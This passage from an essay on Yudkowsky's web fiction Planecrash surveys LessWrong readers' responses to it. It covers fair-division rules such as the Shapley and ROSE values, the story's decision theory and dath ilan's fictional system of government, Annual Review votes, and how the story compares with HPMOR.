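| In proportion to effort | 9 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Equal shares | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |

The commenter excused the children's mistake because of their age. People in Golarion skip the calculation and take equal shares, which is hard on Aylick but gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. The Shapley answer is fairer only if somebody can say how many chips an hour of frustration is worth, and the children had no obvious way to measure that.

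L Rudolf L had described a rule like this as "The Solution", and said that anyone who didn't follow it would provably do something dumb in some situation. A commenter pointed out that the Shapley value is the only possible answer once you accept certain axioms, but that you can reject an axiom without being irrational. A different idea of fairness doesn't by itself expose anyone to a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss). L Rudolf L replied that by "dumb" he had meant breaking the common-sense axioms assumed earlier, but conceded that he used the word in the stronger sense elsewhere.

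An explainer from the American Mathematical Society also presents the result as conditional on its axioms. These include that a person who never contributes anything gets nothing, that people who contribute equally in every case get equal amounts, and that the shares add up to the total. The axioms are reasonable, and a reader who learns the rule from Planecrash should learn them too.

### The ROSE value

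The same commenter mentioned an alternative, the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which its inventor devised while trying to predict how Planecrash would end. The inventor wanted a solution to bargaining problems that, unlike some older ones, didn't reward a player for inventing better ways to hurt everyone else.

When two players can pay each other, one player first gets the initiative. This player claims the best outcome they could have reached without being paid, and gives the other only the minimum needed to secure cooperation. The other player then takes any remaining surplus. The ROSE value is the average of this result and the result with the initiative reversed.

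If Alice builds a machine that destroys some of Bob's payoff whatever he does, neither of their ROSE values changes. Threats that depend on Bob's choices can still work, but only in proportion to what Alice gains from them. If a threat would make her $10 better off and Bob $100 worse off, he pays her about $10 to drop it.

This protection has odd effects elsewhere. One reader considered a baker who has already baked a loaf and will throw it away if Alice doesn't take it. The reader calculated that Alice owes him one cent. If they bargain before he spends a dollar on ingredients, she owes him $1.01, and the reader asked how an honest baker could make a profit that way. The post ends with a list of open problems, the last being what this implies for the ending of Planecrash.

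### The Annual Review

LessWrong's Annual Review, in which users assess and vote on posts from an earlier year, gave the community a formal occasion to discuss the story's value. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* asked reviewers to say how a post had affected their thinking and whether its claims were accurate. According to *Vote in the LessWrong review*, the votes would help decide which posts went into collections of the year's best work. Yudkowsky's announcement of Planecrash was eligible, but it was a short advertisement for a book on another site.

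One reviewer gave the announcement −1, arguing that it contained none of the story's interesting ideas, so including it would make no intellectual progress. The reviewer also thought it would be very hard to find good extracts from the story itself, and compared the task to compiling Robin Hanson's writing, for which a $10,000 bounty had gone unclaimed for more than two years. They had nothing against Planecrash and thought it had been quite influential, but had read only about 15% of it. Whenever they read a longer stretch, they felt an urge to read textbooks instead.

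The reader who had learned to think about reforming civilisations gave +9, the highest rating, for the quality of the story, but wasn't sure how it would fit in the review. This reader suggested printing a few selected pages with a link to the rest. The two readers' opinions were much closer than their votes, because one was mainly rating the announcement and the other the book.

In the final vote, 333 users chose among 168 posts. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* puts the announcement in 51st place, just below the 50 posts that LessWrong celebrated. The post on the ROSE value came 21st.

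## As a statement of Yudkowsky's philosophy, and beside his earlier fiction

One reviewer marked down Yudkowsky's announcement because it contained none of the story's ideas. L Rudolf L's review, posted on 27 December 2024, is mostly about those ideas. He argues that Yudkowsky may be the most important philosopher of the century so far, and that Planecrash is Yudkowsky's clearest statement of his philosophy.

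LessWrong's staff curated the review, which meant keeping it at the top of the front page for about a week and emailing it to 30,000 people, about half of whom usually open the email. The staff member who chose it called it by far the best and easiest explanation of what Planecrash is like. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists it among the highest-scoring posts of 2024, directly after one with 401 points. Quite possibly, more people know the story's ideas from this review than from the story.

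### Characters who think before they act

L Rudolf L recommends Planecrash for its characters as well as its philosophy. People on every side think hard about what their opponents will do, and the cleverer side tends to win, whereas most fiction needs somebody to lose their temper or run alone into a dark forest to keep the plot moving. Queen Abrogail of Cheliax is a despot with a talent for torture, but she spends much of her time annoyed by the incompetence of everyone around her. Hell values tyranny for its own sake, but its devils indulge in it only as far as they can without becoming less effective. L Rudolf L most admires Carissa, whose story is perhaps the best he has read about a character's growing ambition. Another reader found her "a bit too evil" and preferred the gods.

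An entry in the *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest*, run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a good example of this competence. The entry compares the Chelish plot to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose whole life is secretly a television show, but with competent conspirators. Keltham looks for anything that would be more likely if Cheliax were lying to him than if it were honest. He counts being kept in an isolated fortress as weak evidence of a conspiracy, even though his hosts have good excuses for it. He then asks for many books with odd characteristics, which an honest government could get from a big library but forgers couldn't produce fast enough.

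Carissa and a student called Asmodia have to guess which tests Keltham will run and what he will conclude. Asmodia uses a wall to track everything he might notice. When someone slips up, she tells them, in capital letters, how many bits of evidence they have leaked.

When someone asked whether L Rudolf L's review contained spoilers, several people said it had none, or hardly any. Another reader disagreed because one of the story's main lessons is how much a motivated person can infer from a few scraps of information. This reader replied in a simple cipher to avoid spoiling anything further, and predicted that the character Asmodia would say the others were wrong.

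L Rudolf L wrote in his review that all the organisations in the story are "remarkably sane". The strongest objection came from a reader who replied that we mostly see Cheliax on its best behaviour, while its two most powerful people are supervising a project that depends on pleasing Keltham. Once he and Carissa have both gone, the project more or less collapses. Cheliax also punishes people for thinking honestly, and Carissa spends much of the story working out why its religion harms itself so much. The reader would call Cheliax saner than its neighbours, which is a low standard. This seems right, and it makes the story less of a fantasy about competence than the review suggests.

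### The same argument, several times

According to L Rudolf L, Yudkowsky repeatedly uses one method in his philosophy. You take a general problem, such as how to divide the gains from a joint project, list the properties that any sensible answer should have, prove that only one answer has them all, and adopt it. L Rudolf L hadn't realised from the Sequences how central this method was, and says that only Planecrash has given him "a map through the core objects of Yudkowsky's philosophy".

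The move works better for some parts of Law than for others. In Probability, theorems show that anyone who doesn't revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on new evidence, will accept some set of bets that guarantees a loss. In Utility, the claim is that a rational agent acts as if it had given every outcome a number and preferred higher numbers, and that an agent who can't be described this way will sometimes do something obviously foolish.

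L Rudolf L considers Validity the weakest case. First-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has a proof for every statement that is true in all cases, and he believes it is the only logic that combines this with certain other good properties. But it is too weak to uniquely describe even the ordinary counting numbers. Coordination has no single theorem, only what he calls "near-infinite scorn" for groups that stay stuck in a situation they all dislike.

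L Rudolf L illustrates the decision theory with Parfit's hitchhiker. A selfish traveller is stranded in a desert without a wallet. A driver who can tell when people are lying offers a lift to the traveller's hotel in return for $10 on arrival. Causal decision theory tells people to choose whatever act causes the best outcome, so a traveller who follows it would keep the $10 once at the hotel. This traveller can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves them to die. A traveller who follows functional decision theory would pay, and so gets the lift and lives. He thinks functional decision theory is probably a good idea but somewhat underspecified, and notes that academics have said little about it either way.

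He admits that you could instead conclude from the hitchhiker that pure selfishness is bad and that real people aren't purely selfish. Decision theorists set this aside because they want a method that works for any goals. In the awful.systems thread started by blakestacey, YourNetworkIsHaunted was impressed that somebody on LessWrong had summed up "my biggest objection to their entire process" so well. This user thinks removing the context from a problem hides the assumptions behind repugnant conclusions. But mathematicians also remove context to make a result general, so the objection needs a case where the missing details matter.

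A parody in the comments on the review comes closer to providing one. Keltham asks Cheliax for his Shapley value, and a devil agrees without haggling. If Keltham and Cheliax can achieve nothing without each other, each gets half. But an old contract lets a devil veto the project, so the devil's consent is also necessary and each of the three gets a third. Hell then turns out to have a very large committee of devils, each with a veto. With 98 devils, Keltham would get 1%. The parody's author thought a fair rule ought to resist groups that organise themselves to take a larger share, but didn't know what that rule would be. The Shapley value still meets all its axioms here, but it takes the list of participants as given, so Hell can increase its total share by adding devils with vetoes.

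The ending raises a deeper problem for the move. The contest entry ranks what three characters want. Pharasma can keep Creation as it is unless somebody destroys it.

| Character | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keltham | World improved | World destroyed | World as it is |
| Carissa | World improved | World as it is | World destroyed |
| Pharasma | World as it is | World improved | World destroyed |

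The gods don't give in to extortion, so Keltham can get the world improved, but Carissa, who wants the same improvement, can't. Whether the world is improved or left alone therefore depends on how the person making the demand ranks a third outcome, which never happens.

As the entrant points out, this breaks a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires a group's choice between two options to depend only on how its members rank those two. In his impossibility theorem, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy both this condition and a few other reasonable requirements.

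The entrant accepts breaking the condition, because keeping it would mean that Keltham destroys the world when all three would rather improve it. Breaking it means the characters must constantly worry about people changing their own preferences to gain leverage. But this limits the move that L Rudolf L describes. When common-sense requirements contradict each other, the proof doesn't determine which one to give up, so somebody has to decide.

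### How dath ilan governs itself

L Rudolf L gave more space to dath ilan's politics than to anything else, and later called it an underrated part of Yudkowsky's thought. In this multi-layered system, everyone aged 13 or over, and anyone younger who passes certain tests, gives their vote to a Delegate. A Delegate needs at least 50 votes and gains less and less influence from each vote above 200, so that voters can talk to their Delegate. Keltham says that people who can't do this feel they have no control over the government, however fair the arithmetic is.

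Delegates choose Electors, who each represent 4,000 to 25,000 voters. Electors choose about a thousand Representatives, who each represent 300,000 to 3 million voters. The nine candidates with the most votes from Representatives become Legislators, whose power depends on how many voters they represent. A Legislator's power grows more slowly once it is more than twice the median Legislator's.

At each level, people keep a list of three choices. They can remove a name immediately, so they can quickly abandon somebody who has angered them. They must wait 60 days to add one, so a charismatic newcomer can't take over the government in a day. Former Delegates can't serve in other branches of government, which makes it harder for those above them to secure their loyalty with promotions.

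A Legislator has to read each regulation aloud and accept responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the regulation lapses. A Keeper can stop the government from dismissing the head of the military, or cutting their pay, for refusing to crush resistance.

One reader questioned Keltham's claim that people would overthrow a tyranny by all rising up at an obvious moment, such as a solar eclipse. The government would know about the eclipse too, and could prepare. Someone replied that most oppressive governments have been unable to withstand a mass uprising and that soldiers often join in, as they did in Russia in February 1917. That is a fair answer if everybody does rise up together, and dath ilan rehearses every year so that they will.

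L Rudolf L likes the design because it combines a clear view of incentives with humane aims. The evidence for it is fictional, though. Keltham explains that dath ilani cities tried direct democracy, which worked with 50 voters and failed with 10,000, but Yudkowsky invented both the experiments and the voters, who are on average much like him.

### A worldview or a theory

L Rudolf L qualifies his admiration by saying that none of the main technical ideas is Yudkowsky's own, apart from some of the decision theory. Yudkowsky's achievement was to fit them into one system covering logic, knowledge, decisions, the greatest danger (AI that doesn't share human aims) and what a good society would look like. The system seems to come with proofs, but readers have to collect them from essays, papers, long dialogues and fan fiction.

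He thinks much of the mathematics is correct, but people still dispute how much the theorems about rational agents imply, whether the decision theory works, and the most extreme version of the argument about AI. He concludes that Yudkowsky's predictions, including those about AI, are more like those of a worldview than those of a tested scientific theory. He is also impatient with people who dismiss Yudkowsky for being uncouth or for speculating.

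He returned to the subject by reviewing his own post for LessWrong's Annual Review of 2024 posts, in which 363 people voted. By then he had been reading the philosophers Paul Feyerabend and Isaiah Berlin, and trusted single systems less than before. He now compared Yudkowsky's philosophy to a theory in macroeconomics, which sometimes makes coherent predictions, rather than one in physics. He expected it to be an important step that later thinkers would correct. He wrote that there was some chance he would one day regret doubting it, "except that in such a world I expect to be dead from the AIs". *Voting results for the 2024 review* mentions his review as one of the most interesting.

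In the same piece he argued that many people in AI safety believe they have moved on from Yudkowsky to something more balanced. He thinks they have kept some of his certainty but lost the coherence that supported it. If he is right, Planecrash is useful even to people who reject its philosophy, because it shows them in full a system they may still partly hold.

The staff member who curated the review wished it had summarised the plot, so another reader supplied a summary. Someone who had spent "an unreasonable chunk of 2025" on Planecrash praised how much of it the review covered, but thought it neglected the ideas that the story never states outright. Much of the book seemed to this reader to be a metaphor for building artificial general intelligence.

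The review does discuss one such parallel. The gods are superintelligent but can send humans only tiny amounts of instruction. The priests of Cheliax worry about how to let a mind much cleverer than their own steer them, which reverses AI researchers' worry about how to steer such a mind.

Another reader thought anthropics, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist and find ourselves where we do, was missing. The characters often discuss many worlds and "realityfluid", roughly a measure of how real something is, and wonder whether their lives follow the conventions of fiction. The same reader thought Yudkowsky believed that the past must have a beginning, and asked him about it. Yudkowsky pointed to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which implies that any first-order theory with an infinite model also has larger infinite models.

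A commenter tried to reconstruct the argument. If the past were infinite, the theorem might leave the size of that infinity undetermined, and so your place in time. But the theorem doesn't itself imply that the past had a beginning, and the commenter warned that the passage may be there just to sound like something very wise beings would know. That possibility makes it hard to treat any novel as a statement of philosophy, even when its author can answer questions.

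### Beside HPMOR

In *2022 Survey Results*, 51 of 186 respondents had found LessWrong through HPMOR, more than through any other route. HPMOR was also the favourite book of 15 of the 113 people who answered that question, three times as many as chose the runner-up, Dan Simmons's *Hyperion*. Planecrash got at most one vote. Four respondents counted glowfic among their communities.

A year later, 149 of 558 respondents had come through HPMOR, which was still the most common route for people who had arrived in the previous five years. Six people called glowfic the most important community in their lives, and one gave their politics as "dath ilan". These figures show how widely a novel by Yudkowsky can spread his ideas, but they don't measure Planecrash's readership, since people can read it without feeling part of the glowfic community.

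Some readers love both Planecrash and HPMOR. One had found characters as intelligent as Planecrash's only in HPMOR and a fan novel based on the manga *Naruto*. Another thought that Planecrash made Golarion logically coherent, much as HPMOR did with Harry Potter's world. A third saw the same attitude to conflict in all of Yudkowsky's fiction. His characters bargain with those whose values overlap with their own and use force when the values are irreconcilable. The baby-eating aliens of his earlier story "Three Worlds Collide" lose access to a large part of the universe, Harry transfigures Voldemort without asking him, and Carissa and her allies deny several gods what they want.

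But readers who love HPMOR don't always like Planecrash, as Razied and the podcaster found. One LessWrong user asked a fan for a review of any length because many people who had loved HPMOR and the Sequences couldn't decide whether to start Planecrash. A reader who loved it warned that it was "definitely weirder than HPMOR". The defender who said that people read fiction for hours but avoid study gave a good reason to put philosophy into novels, and the survey figures for HPMOR support it. The argument is weaker for Planecrash, because a reader who gives up during the first thread would have learned more from an essay.

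The contest entrant loved Planecrash but thought it got worse as lintamande's share of the writing shrank. The entrant considered Yudkowsky good at plots, worlds and interesting thoughts, but thought his characters tend to sound alike, citing a proud senior devil who whines rather like Draco in Yudkowsky's earlier work. The entrant also thought the last two threads read more like a summary than a story, but forgave this because so much was left to resolve.

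As a layman, the entrant found the decision theory convincing, and planned to use the story's other ideas "alongside all my existing ideas and not follow them off any cliffs". Many readers struggled with the format, but the entrant thought it made the story more approachable than an ordinary book. The entrant wasn't sure how much the average person would enjoy Planecrash, but told anyone who had reached the end of the review to try it.

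### Outside the community

Yudkowsky has joked about outsiders not reading Planecrash. L Rudolf L says Yudkowsky uses it to troll well-known machine learning researchers, and Yudkowsky once joked about Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, refusing to read it. An admirer replied that, joking aside, the story was arguably one of the most comprehensive ways to learn decision theory.

L Rudolf L complains that Yudkowsky has left the clearest account of his philosophy scattered across "an R-rated role-playing-game fanfic" on an obscure forum. He also links to Yudkowsky's explanation of why he doesn't put more effort into academia, which blakestacey summarized as "the grapes were totally sour".
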